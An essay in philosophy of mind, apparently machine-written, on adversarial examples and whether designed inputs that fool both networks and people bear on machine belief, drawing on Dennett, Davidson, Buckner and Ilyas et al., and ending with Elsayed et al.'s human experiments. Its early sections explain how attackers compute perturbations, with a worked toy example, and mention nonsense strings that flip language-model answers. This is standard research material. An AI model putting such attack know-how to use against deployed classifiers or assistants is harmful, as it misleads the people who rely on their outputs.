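# Adversarial examples that fool humans and the parity argument about machine belief

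## Adversarial examples and the intentional stance

An adversarial example is an input designed, usually by computation, to make a system give a wrong answer. The best-known ones are photographs. A neural network may label ordinary photographs very well, yet label a panda as a gibbon after pixel changes that a person cannot see. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) notes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that the network in the panda case gave "gibbon" a confidence of 99.3 per cent.

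Errors like this interest philosophers because they look so unlike the mistakes of a creature with beliefs about what is in front of it, and some people have concluded that such networks have no beliefs. According to the parity argument, designed inputs can mislead people in a similar way, and since nobody infers from this that people lack beliefs, the vulnerability alone cannot show that machines lack them. Whether this reply works depends partly on engineering (how the misleading inputs come about, and how closely the human cases match) and partly on what it takes to have a belief.

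### How an attacker makes an adversarial image

A digital image is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Ordinary files store values from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to between 0 and 1. An image classifier takes this list and returns a probability for every label in a fixed set, such as 70 per cent for cat and 20 per cent for dog. These probabilities also depend on the classifier's internal parameters, called weights. To train the classifier, engineers measure how wrong its output is on an image whose label they know, work out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, make that change, and repeat the process many times. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same kind of calculation to work out how to change the pixels.

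Call the original image x. The change that the attacker adds to it, δ, is the perturbation. A targeted perturbation aims at one chosen wrong answer, t, and the attacker's problem is then:

minimise −log P(t | x + δ) over δ, subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

Here P(t | x + δ) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target label for the altered image. The negative logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0, so making this quantity small makes the target label probable. The number ε caps the size of the perturbation, and a further condition keeps every pixel within the valid range for an image file. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, so the attacker just lowers the probability of the correct one.

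Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), instead fixed the wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce it. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the error on the target label, adjusting the weighting until the label changed. In one demonstration, they perturbed a random selection of correctly labelled photographs so that a network labelled every one an ostrich.

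A toy classifier illustrates a single step of the search. Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightness 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, and the only labels are "cat" and "dog". The classifier multiplies the pixels by the weights 2, −3, −1 and 4, adds up the results and subtracts 2.5, which gives a score of −1. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability for "dog" of 27 per cent, so the answer is "cat". An attacker who knows the weights and wants "dog" would brighten the first and fourth pixels, whose weights are positive, and darken the other two. Changing each pixel by 0.05 this way raises the score to −0.5 and the probability of "dog" to 38 per cent. Two more steps of the same size raise the probability to 62 per cent, which changes the label to "dog".

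A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so the attacker computes the gradient, a list of how fast the error would change if each pixel changed slightly. (In the toy case the gradient is just the list of weights times a common factor.) *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that one crude step is often enough. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount, according to its sign. This version was untargeted. Later ones aim at a chosen label and repeat the step many times, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) records.

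In the four-pixel image the attacker had to move each pixel by 0.15, or about 38 of the 255 brightness levels, which anyone would notice. Real images have far more pixels, so an attacker facing a simple additive classifier like this one can move each pixel much less. Goodfellow and colleagues express the shift in the score as ε × m × n, where ε is how far each pixel moves, m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of pixels. With 10,000 pixels and weights of magnitude 0.1, much smaller than in the four-pixel example, moving every pixel by a single brightness level shifts the score by about 3.9, enough to raise "dog" from 27 per cent to 95. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.04.

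Experiments show that computed changes fool classifiers much more effectively than random ones. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51 per cent right. Computed perturbations about a sixteenth that size reduced classifiers' accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple classifier that told 3s from 7s, and computed changes raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. These changes were visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

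The size of a perturbation is commonly measured in two ways. The maximum-change measure is the largest change to any pixel value, and the total-change measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The first step in the toy example moved four pixels by 0.05 each, so its maximum change is 0.05 and its total change is 0.1. Moving only the fourth pixel, by 0.1, would give the same total change but double the maximum change.

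The choice of measure also affects which attack is best. Under a cap on the maximum change, the best attack changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. Under a cap on the total change, it changes the most influential pixels the most. In the toy example, a total change of 0.1 distributed this way raises the score by 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the even step. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes versions of the one-step method for both measures. Neither measures what people notice. For example, the same total change can appear as a faint haze over the whole picture or as one obvious speck.

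All of this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the system's internal parameters and can compute which change to the input has the most effect. According to Buckner, researchers at first expected adversarial examples to work only on the network whose parameters they had used, and were surprised to find that many also fooled other networks, which even gave the same wrong labels. An adversarial example is said to transfer when it fools a system other than the one it was computed on. Transfer is uneven. When Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations on one digit classifier and tried them on another, the error rate ranged from 2 to 87 per cent depending on the pair. Transfer matters for the parity argument because nobody has white-box access to a human brain, so an experimenter who wants to try such images on people has to compute them on networks and hope that they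 transfer.

Researchers still dispute why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the kind of additive behaviour seen in the toy classifier, and suggested that deep networks behave like that classifier near any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found instead that networks departed from additive behaviour more in the adversarial direction than in random ones. So the arithmetic above, which is exact for simple classifiers, is only suggestive for deep ones.

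Buckner gives more weight to work by Ilyas and colleagues from 2019, who trained networks only on adversarial images and found that they classified ordinary photographs well. This would be very odd if the perturbations were meaningful only to one badly fitted network. It suggests that they contain patterns that people cannot make out but that correlate with the target label in ordinary photographs. If so, "gibbon" is a less arbitrary answer than it looks, though no easier for a human observer to predict.

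For language models, counterparts to these images include meaningless-looking strings of characters and rare tokens (tokens are the units of text the models process) that sharply change the models' output.

### Three stances towards a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's next move.

Taking the physical stance means predicting the move from the machine's physical make-up and the laws of nature. Tracing every current from the touch on the screen to the reply would be hopeless in practice, but the physical stance is the right one for breakdowns, as when a dead battery means there will be no move. From the design stance, one ignores the electronics and assumes that the program will do what its makers built it to do. Someone with the code and enough patience could work out the move by following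 the instructions. From the intentional stance, one ignores the code as well and treats the program as a rational agent that knows the rules and the position and wants to win. One then works out the best move and expects the program to play it. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope was the intentional stance.

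The intentional stance is more convenient than the design stance, but it assumes more. Predictions from either stance fail if something breaks. An intentional prediction also fails if the thing works as built but has what Dennett calls "design weaknesses and lapses". A chess program with a weakness in certain endgames will make moves there that nobody could foresee by asking what the best move is. Adversarial images seem to exploit weaknesses of this sort. An attacker who has the network's weights and gradient can predict the label "gibbon" from the design stance, but the label will baffle someone who supposed that the network could see a panda and would label it accordingly.

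### Interpretationism, and why odd behaviour matters to it

People often take the intentional stance without making a theoretical claim. They might say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, an example from Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*. Interpretationism, by contrast, is the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has such states. This formulation comes from Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, who cite Dennett and Donald Davidson as sources for the view.

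In 1971 Dennett was still happy to leave open whether one called the chess computer's states beliefs or something else, since the predictions came out the same. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further. Any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer, he argued, in the fullest sense of the word. (Confusingly, he uses "interpretationism" there for a looser view, on which having a belief is a matter of interpretation in the way that having style is. He accepted the label only in part, because he held that whether the stance succeeds with a given system is a plain matter of fact.)

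One worry is that this view attributes belief too easily. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would always be right to predict that it will not move. Dennett answers that the lectern does not qualify as a believer because the intentional stance gives us no prediction we did not already have.

The opposite worry is that belief is only a convenience for observers who can't predict behavior from physics. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. He says they would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for the same shares. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes the idea more exact by saying that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a full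 item-by-item list. He illustrates this with frames of 900 dots that form black bars, overlaid with varying amounts of random noise. The bars are still there when noise takes up a quarter of the frame. In the noisiest frame, the exceptions take as long to list as the dots themselves, so the pattern is gone. On this view, beliefs and desires are a short description of what a creature does that holds despite a fair amount of noise.

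Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, is more demanding than Dennett. He agrees that thoughts are by nature open to interpretation ("what we could not interpret is not thought"), and that an interpreter has to find a creature largely rational to find any beliefs in it. But he holds that computers play chess only metaphorically. To play, one must want to win, which requires a general idea of winning and many other desires that may compete with it. A computer that supplies the departure time of a flight from Turin does not know when the flight leaves unless it also knows what a flight is and where Turin is. Davidson adds that a thinker must have learned from causal contact with the things it thinks about. So the chess program that at least modestly passes Dennett's test fails Davidson's. Both agree that a system with no rational pattern in its behaviour has no beliefs, true or false.

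That agreement is why strange behaviour matters philosophically. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, as Dennett describes him, held a rival view, that beliefs are structures written in the brain. On Fodor's view, odd behaviour may be only interference that masks a belief-forming process that is working well, and finding out whether a system has beliefs would require looking inside it. For an interpretationist, having beliefs consists in fitting the pattern, so behaviour that does not fit counts directly against the system having beliefs.

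However, an error alone does not amount to a false belief. In *True Believers*, Dennett requires that a false belief have a history made up mostly of true ones. A man who believes there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar, where the stool is, and that he seems to see a snake, so it makes sense that he runs away. A creature that has been tricked can still have beliefs. Dennett observes that we continue to explain a mouse's behavior by its beliefs after we have fooled it into a stupid one.

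Behaviour is unintelligible at the intentional level when no reasonable assignment of beliefs and desires would explain or predict it. The panda labelled "gibbon" may be an example, because the picture still looks like a panda and an observer could point to nothing that would lead a sensible agent to answer "gibbon". Dennett says that our tolerance for such behaviour has limits, but he doesn't specify them. He adds that we grow more guarded about ascribing beliefs as behaviour gets less adaptable, as with the duckling that follows the first moving thing it sees and "believes", in scare quotes, that this is its mother. His test is therefore one of degree, and a single bizarre output cannot fail it, because the result depends on how much of the system's other behaviour the ascribed beliefs still predict.

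## From unintelligible behaviour to no beliefs, and the parity reply

Most mistakes give no reason to doubt that whoever makes them has beliefs. People often act on false beliefs, and they also do things they know to be wrong. To argue from strange behaviour that something has no beliefs, one must point to some other kind of failure.

### Three grades of failure

Suppose a visitor to a stage set reaches for the handle of a door painted on the back wall. Her belief that the door is real is false, but it fits the panels, hinges and handle she saw. Anyone who knew what was in front of her, and that she wanted to leave, could have predicted the mistake. They could also have predicted that she would then feel flat canvas, look surprised and go to find another exit.

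Slips are different, because the agent knows better. A man who moved house last month drives home from work to his old address. He knows where he lives and wants to get there, so his beliefs and desires give him no reason to take the turning he took. Habit explains the turning, which is an explanation from the design stance. But his beliefs and desires still explain nearly everything around the slip, such as why he was driving at that hour and why he swore and turned the car round. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a related case, a student who knows the material but fails the test out of anxiety. They use it to warn that a language model can fail a test of an ability it has, which cognitive scientists call competence without performance.

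Behaviour is unintelligible at the intentional level when no belief that the agent could reasonably have formed would give it a reason to act that way, and nothing else it does suggests that it knew better. An agent that labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" may know little about bears, may have mixed up two captions, or may be behaving unintelligibly in this sense. To find out which, we have to look at what the agent could see and what else it does.

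In the panda example, the network labels the perturbed picture "gibbon". Saying that it falsely believes the animal is a gibbon adds little to this, because a classifier does nothing else that the belief might explain. The belief also doesn't fit anything that people can see in the picture.

On the network's behaviour alone, "unintelligible" seems a fairer verdict than "slip". There is a reasonable case for "slip", since the network had labelled the unaltered photograph correctly, and Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which an unaltered photograph arguably provides. But the lost driver notices his mistake, and the classifier shows no sign of having noticed anything. The figures reproduced in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) if anything count against a slip, because the network was only 57.7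 per cent confident of "panda" on the original, far less than it was of "gibbon" on the altered copy. The verdict of "unintelligible" still depends on assuming that the network had nothing to go on except what people can see.

A language model is harder to place. Suppose a model correctly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, but answers "Sydney" when someone adds a meaningless string of characters to the question. The answer itself is intelligible, since many people believe that the capital is Sydney, but the change of answer is not, because the string was no reason to change. We can, however, question the model further. If it goes on to plan a trip to Sydney to see the federal parliament, a false belief explains both the answer and the plan, however oddly the belief arose. If it corrects itself in the next reply, the answer looks more like a slip. If it keeps giving different answers,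 we can't ascribe any belief about the capital to it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls instability under small changes of wording potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

### The argument against machine belief

With that definition, the argument that networks have no beliefs can run as follows.

1. A system has beliefs only if ascribing beliefs and desires to it explains its behaviour well.
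2. Small computed changes to the input can make neural networks behave in ways that are unintelligible at the intentional level.
3. If such changes can make a system's behaviour unintelligible, then ascribing beliefs and desires to it does not explain its behaviour well, even if it seemed to do so before.
4. Therefore, neural networks do not have beliefs.

The first premise comes from interpretationism, and anyone who thinks, like Fodor, that beliefs are structures inside the system can reject it. The second rests on cases like the panda. The third is the most doubtful, since it uses what an attacker can make a system do to judge how well we can explain the system's behaviour in general. Almost none of the photographs a network processes in ordinary use contain a computed perturbation, and random noise of the same size does little harm, so it is unclear why a few unusual images should matter.

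An interpretationist can't dismiss adversarial examples, however. On this view, as Lederman and Mahowald explain it, people have beliefs because ascribing beliefs explains both their actual and their counterfactual behaviour, meaning what they would do in situations that may never arise. For almost any photograph that an ordinary image classifier labels correctly, there is another that it would get wrong, though people cannot tell the two apart. How often the classifier fails on such nearby images depends on how they are chosen. If we pick images near the panda at random, it will get nearly all of them right, but if an attacker picks them, it may get none right. Much of the disagreement over the third premise is about which of these measures matters, and interpretationism alone does not settle that.

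Arguments like this predate the current language models. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) set out to explain why optimism about AI keeps ending in disappointment. She wrote that deep networks often learn shortcuts, statistical associations that give the right answer for the wrong reason, and that the sources of their brittleness were still poorly understood. But she thought their "non-humanlike errors and vulnerability to adversarial perturbations" made it clear that they do not understand the data they process, at least not in the human sense. Her claim is about understanding, and a system might lack human understanding but still have beliefs of some simpler sort. Lederman and Mahowald, for instance, are willing to attribute beliefs to rabbits and spiders.

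*Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (2022) uses the panda and an altered stop sign as empirical evidence that networks do not understand the representations they learn. Yet it grants that training can make networks steadily better at resisting such attacks, and falls back on the claim that machines lack conscious experience. If that is the real reason, the panda example adds little support, and even a network that nobody could fool would still lack understanding.

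Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, formalise a more cautious line of reasoning, which they call the robustness strategy. It applies to any cognitive capability, and belief can be one case. In slightly shortened form:

1. If a model has a capability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of that type.
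3. So we should lower our confidence that it has the capability, because the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They illustrate it with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor starts to wonder whether the student cheated or memorised questions the tutor kept reusing. The failures matter chiefly because they cast doubt on the successes. Similarly, the panda error might make us suspect that the network never relied on the animal's shape, even in the photographs it got right. Goodfellow and colleagues had a similar worry when they compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, a false front that holds up only where visitors normally go.

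The conclusion is weaker than "neural networks do not have beliefs", and a calculation with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that a system has beliefs. She thinks a system with beliefs would have a 30 per cent chance of failing in this strange way, and a system without them a 90 per cent chance. When she sees the failure, her confidence should fall to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.36), or 33 per cent. But suppose she then learns that systems with beliefs fail like this more often than she thought. If the chance is really 60 per cent, her confidence should fall only to 50 per cent. If it is 90 per cent, the failure is equally likely with or without beliefs, so her confidence should stay at 60 per cent.

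Grzankowski and colleagues think the strategy is sound in principle but easy to misuse, because a failure may have another explanation. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry". Models do not receive the word letter by letter, but perhaps as the three chunks "str", "aw" and "berry", so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. No similar explanation is readily available when a meaningless string changes a model's answer.

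### The parity reply

Another explanation of a failure is that minds in general are prone to it. Grzankowski and colleagues take several examples from the psychology of human error. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream, wake" often confidently report that the word "sleep" was on it. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Smaller and earlier language models often gave the same answer.

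Language models have also made mistakes with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says that the injured boy is "my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but models have given the same answer when the riddle is rewritten so that the mother is the one who died. Some users took this as proof that the models cannot reason. Grzankowski and colleagues think the mistake has much the same explanation as the Moses error, in which a familiar question prompts its familiar answer too quickly, and nobody infers from the Moses error that people cannot reason.

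Neither they nor Buckner set this out as a numbered argument about adversarial examples and belief. The argument below is a reconstruction of the one their replies suggest.

1. Designed inputs can manipulate people too, so that what they do is unintelligible at the intentional level.
2. These human failures are of the same kind as the failures of neural networks.
3. We know of more and stranger failures in networks because attackers have far better access to networks than to brains.
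4. We do not conclude from the human failures that people lack beliefs.
5. Therefore, such failures cannot by themselves show that neural networks lack beliefs.

The parity argument uses people as a counterexample. If people have beliefs even though designed inputs can make their behaviour unintelligible, then the third premise of the argument against machine belief, that any system open to such manipulation lacks beliefs, is false. This does not settle whether networks have beliefs. Davidson could accept the whole parity argument and still deny, on his own grounds, that a chess program believes anything.

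If the Moses question were the only evidence, I would have said that the human errors don't support the first premise very well, since someone who answers "two" has simply read too fast.

Someone who remembers seeing "sleep" has a false belief that fits the list she studied. Both mistakes are intelligible. They show that believers can fail in systematic and surprising ways, which weakens the robustness strategy. But the parity argument depends on finding human behaviour that is as hard to explain as the answer "gibbon". Grzankowski and colleagues offer their cases only as suggestive, and they accept that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence against a capability.

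Some vision scientists deny that people have this vulnerability. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), there are no known adversarial examples for human vision in the proper sense. People do misjudge hard images, ambiguous images and visual illusions, but on this view it is a mistake to call these adversarial, and human and machine vision differ in an important way because only networks are known to be vulnerable. Part of the dispute is about how to define the term. Buckner notes that researchers define adversarial attacks as changes that alter a machine's classification but not a person's, and under that definition no evidence could show that people are vulnerable. Without that restriction, experiments can test whether they are.

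The first premise of the parity argument has two versions. In the actual version, people are already this vulnerable, and existing images or other inputs show it. In the conditional version, people would be this vulnerable if an attacker could compute inputs for a particular brain as precisely as attackers now compute them for a network. The absence of known human cases is strong evidence against the actual version but very weak evidence against the conditional one, because nobody has ever had the access to a brain that the condition describes.

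The conditional version has its own problems. Its evidence must be indirect, and its fourth premise changes from a description of what people conclude to a judgement about what we ought to conclude if we learned that some pattern no one has ever seen could scramble a neighbour's answers. Most of us would probably still ascribe beliefs to the neighbour. But an interpretationist can't dismiss the possibility of such a pattern as irrelevant, because counterfactual behaviour bears on whether people have beliefs, just as it does for networks.

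Buckner begins his own defence of networks by attributing to their critics a bias he calls "anthropofabulation", which is taking human performance as the standard for a mental ability and then exaggerating how good that performance is. He borrows the diagnosis from research on animals, where some experimenters tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, then attributed the difference in results to species. Buckner thinks people overlook such differences in test conditions because they assume that human reasoning needs no help from its surroundings.

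On adversarial examples, Buckner objects that a classifier has to choose a label from a fixed list, whereas a person can say that a picture is just a meaningless pattern. An inkblot may look like a duck without appearing to be one, and nobody trained the networks to make that distinction, which even children and adult chimpanzees find hard. In an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, he complains that critics compare a network's quick, intuitive judgement with a person's considered one.

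This reply works well for images that are meaningless to people. It is much weaker for the panda, because the network chose another label even though "panda" was on the list. A person with the same list and little time to think would presumably still choose "panda". Buckner also cites an experiment in which perturbed images misled people who saw them only briefly, but he describes it as still controversial. He wants only to show that the usual comparisons do not establish that networks are alien, and he says he is not trying to prove a deep similarity. A fairer comparison might still show that networks are alien.

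### Features that people do not notice

Proponents of the parity argument accept that "gibbon" is an unintelligible answer and reply that people can be brought to give such answers too. A more direct reply is that the network may be responding to something in the altered image that really does correlate with gibbons, in which case the answer only looks senseless because people cannot see what that is.

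The main evidence is the work already mentioned by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any rule f that turns an image x into a number. For a task with two labels, give the labels the values y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label:

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

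It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed to every image:

average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. Suppose a faint texture agrees with the label by 0.2 on average, and an attacker can shift its value by 0.5 on any image. Under attack, the average falls to −0.3, so the texture indicates the wrong label. An attacker can't shift the shape of an ear as easily.

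To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong label for each photograph in a labelled set. They computed a small targeted perturbation that made an ordinary network give that label, and stored the altered image under it. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a cat got the label "cat", though people would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images, all of which seem mislabelled to people, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

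They chose the wrong labels either at random, so that visible shapes barely predicted the label, or by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. The fixed rule is the harsher test, because a network that learned to call dog shapes "cat" would mislabel ordinary dogs. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary photographs for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and for a selection from the larger ImageNet collection.

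| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, wrong labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The networks did far better, even though a person would have called every training picture mislabelled, so the perturbations towards "cat" must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of cats. The result also helps to explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the fixed-rule collection, and the types that learned most from it were also those that the original attacks fooled most often.

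Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, and it doesn't favour features people recognise, such as ears. If the perturbation added to the panda image contained features that usually go with gibbons, the network's answer begins to look like a false belief that fits what the network detected, as the visitor's belief fitted the painted door. Buckner compares this to the case of birds that have four types of colour receptor where most people have three. A bird's choice of a drab-looking mate may baffle us, but it makes sense once we learn that the mate's plumage has a colour we can't see.

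This defence does not cover every case, since Ilyas and colleagues concede that some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but contain nothing useful for a second network to learn, and the errors they cause still lack a reason. Buckner also reports Eric Wallace's objection that the second network in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment was only picking up what the first had learned from correctly labelled photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that this happens, but answer that the perturbations could have passed on only non-robust features. That seems right, and it leaves their main result intact.

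A more damaging finding is that the hidden features have few uses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them alongside robust features in four types of training. One used labelled images, and in the other three networks learned from unlabelled images, for instance by filling in missing patches. On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79 per cent of the full-image accuracy in every type of training, while non-robust features gave as little as 31 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. A shortcut can still be a reason for an answer, but it is closer to a trick for passing a test than to knowledge of what gibbons look like, which was Mitchell's complaint.

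Buckner suggests that the features may be artefacts rather than real patterns in the world or random noise. By artefacts he means systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between the world and the instrument that records it. The Gibbs phenomenon is an example. When engineers add smooth waves together to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots the signal beside the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. Engineers can use the overshoot to locate the jump, but it is misleading about how high the signal goes.

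If "gibbon" rests on an artefact, the network may still have had a reason for it. The pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, and a naive listener may conclude that the horn itself has changed. That conclusion is false but intelligible, and the Doppler effect that produces it is one of Buckner's examples of an artefact. It is harder to explain why the network gave more weight to the hidden feature than to everything else, including the panda's face and markings, which were still there. A person who noticed a gibbon-like texture on an obvious panda would be puzzled but stay with "panda". Ordinary photographs rarely set the two kinds of evidence against each other, so a network has little opportunity to learn which to prefer. But this is an explanation from the design stance, and it does not make 99.3 per cent confidence sensible.

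A rival account makes the error look more like a slip. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference is normally small. But if a hundred unrelated features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1, they raise "gibbon" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in total, even though the picture has no gibbon-like feature.

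In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made networks more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence from a real image classifier was indirect, and it supported only the second finding. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that superposition is sufficient for the vulnerability but not necessary. The two accounts may also be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to pack together and they overlap less. On artificial data, where the researchers had decided in advance which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. If real networks work the same way, some perturbations may give a network a reason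 for its wrong answer while others only disrupt its processing, and we cannot tell which has happened from the label "gibbon" alone.

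## Experiments with brief and with unlimited viewing

Nobody has white-box access to a human brain, so researchers make images that fool many different networks and test whether people make the same mistakes. One team, mostly at Google, has run the main experiments. In its first study, people saw each image for less than a tenth of a second, and in a later one they could look for as long as they liked.

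### A glimpse of a perturbed image

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed their images on ten classifiers at once. An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool one that the attacker has never seen, and they hoped it would also be more likely to fool people. They combined the networks by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities, which is low if even one network gives the target label a very low probability. For example, if there are two labels and two networks give the target 90 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the ordinary average is about 45 per cent. The geometric mean, rescaled so that the two labels add up to 100 per cent, is about 9 per cent.

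They also put a simulated retina in front of each network. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so an attack on an ordinary network might depend on details near the edge of the picture that no participant could see. The simulated retina blurred each part of the image according to its distance from the centre, based on measurements from macaques and on the picture's size and distance from the participants.

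The photographs came from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. The researchers perturbed each photograph towards the other category in its pair, for instance a cat towards "dog", changing brightness by at most 32 levels out of 255. A change of that size is noticeable, but someone with time to look will usually still see a cat. The researchers left out photographs of pets on large green lawns, because nearly all of those pets were dogs and participants could have answered from the colour. An answer counted as a mistake if it differed from the label people had given the unaltered photograph. This avoids the definition Buckner mentions, under which no person could ever be fooled.

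Each of the 38 participants looked at a cross, saw an image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then saw ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, for 20 milliseconds each. The masks cut short the brain's processing of the image. The participant then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Each participant saw between 140 and 950 images.

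The short exposure had two purposes. People with plenty of time make almost no mistakes on pictures like these, so a weak influence would not show up in their answers. A brief glimpse also leaves time for little more than one forward pass of signals through the visual system, which is closer to how the ten networks worked. But *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* found that hurrying people also makes them worse at recognising pictures altered by colour changes, blur or noise. Extra errors on perturbed images would therefore prove little unless the researchers could separate the effect of this particular perturbation from that of clutter in general.

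As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. A flipped perturbation has the same size by either measure and much the same texture, but it no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks not used in the attack, flipped perturbations produced the targeted answer at most 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 57 to 89 per cent for upright ones. If people also made more mistakes with upright perturbations than with flipped ones, clutter alone could not explain the difference.

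People made more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, but this could happen even if the upright one added nothing dog-like. It might cover the parts of the picture people use to recognize the cat, such as its ears, while the flipped one covers the wall behind the cat.

The researchers dealt with this by including trials on which both answers were wrong. They perturbed a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, towards "cat" or "dog" (with a slightly larger maximum change of 40 levels) and made participants choose between those two answers. Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". A participant who said "dog" whenever she was unsure would match the target half the time, because half the images were perturbed towards each animal. So if participants reliably chose the target more than half the time, the perturbation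 influenced their choices.

In all three groups, people chose the targeted answer more than half the time. The table shows this result with the others. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if flipping the perturbation had no effect on people.

| Group | Ordinary network fooled | Adversarially trained network fooled | Steering of people when both answers were wrong | People's accuracy, upright v. flipped |
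|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 87% | 89% | Intermediate | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Spiders and snakes | 85% | 87% | Strongest | Lower (p = 0.05) |
| Broccoli and cabbages | 57% | 74% | Weakest | Lower (p < 0.001) |

Steering was strongest for spiders and snakes, but the loss of accuracy was least certain there. One reason for the uncertainty may be that only 24 people were tested in that group, compared with 35 for pets and 32 for vegetables. People answered fastest in the group with the strongest steering and slowest in the group with the weakest. Elsayed and colleagues interpret faster answers as a sign of confidence. Three groups are weak evidence of a pattern, but the researchers found the same tendency within groups.

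Buckner complained that classifiers have to pick from a fixed list when a person could decline to answer. Participants here also had to pick from a fixed list, so someone who saw an aeroplane had no button for it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test that includes a "cannot tell" button, because otherwise the results mix recognition with lucky guesses. Guessing can't explain why the answers leaned towards the target, but without such a button we can't tell whether anyone thought they had seen a dog or was just picking the less unlikely of two bad answers.

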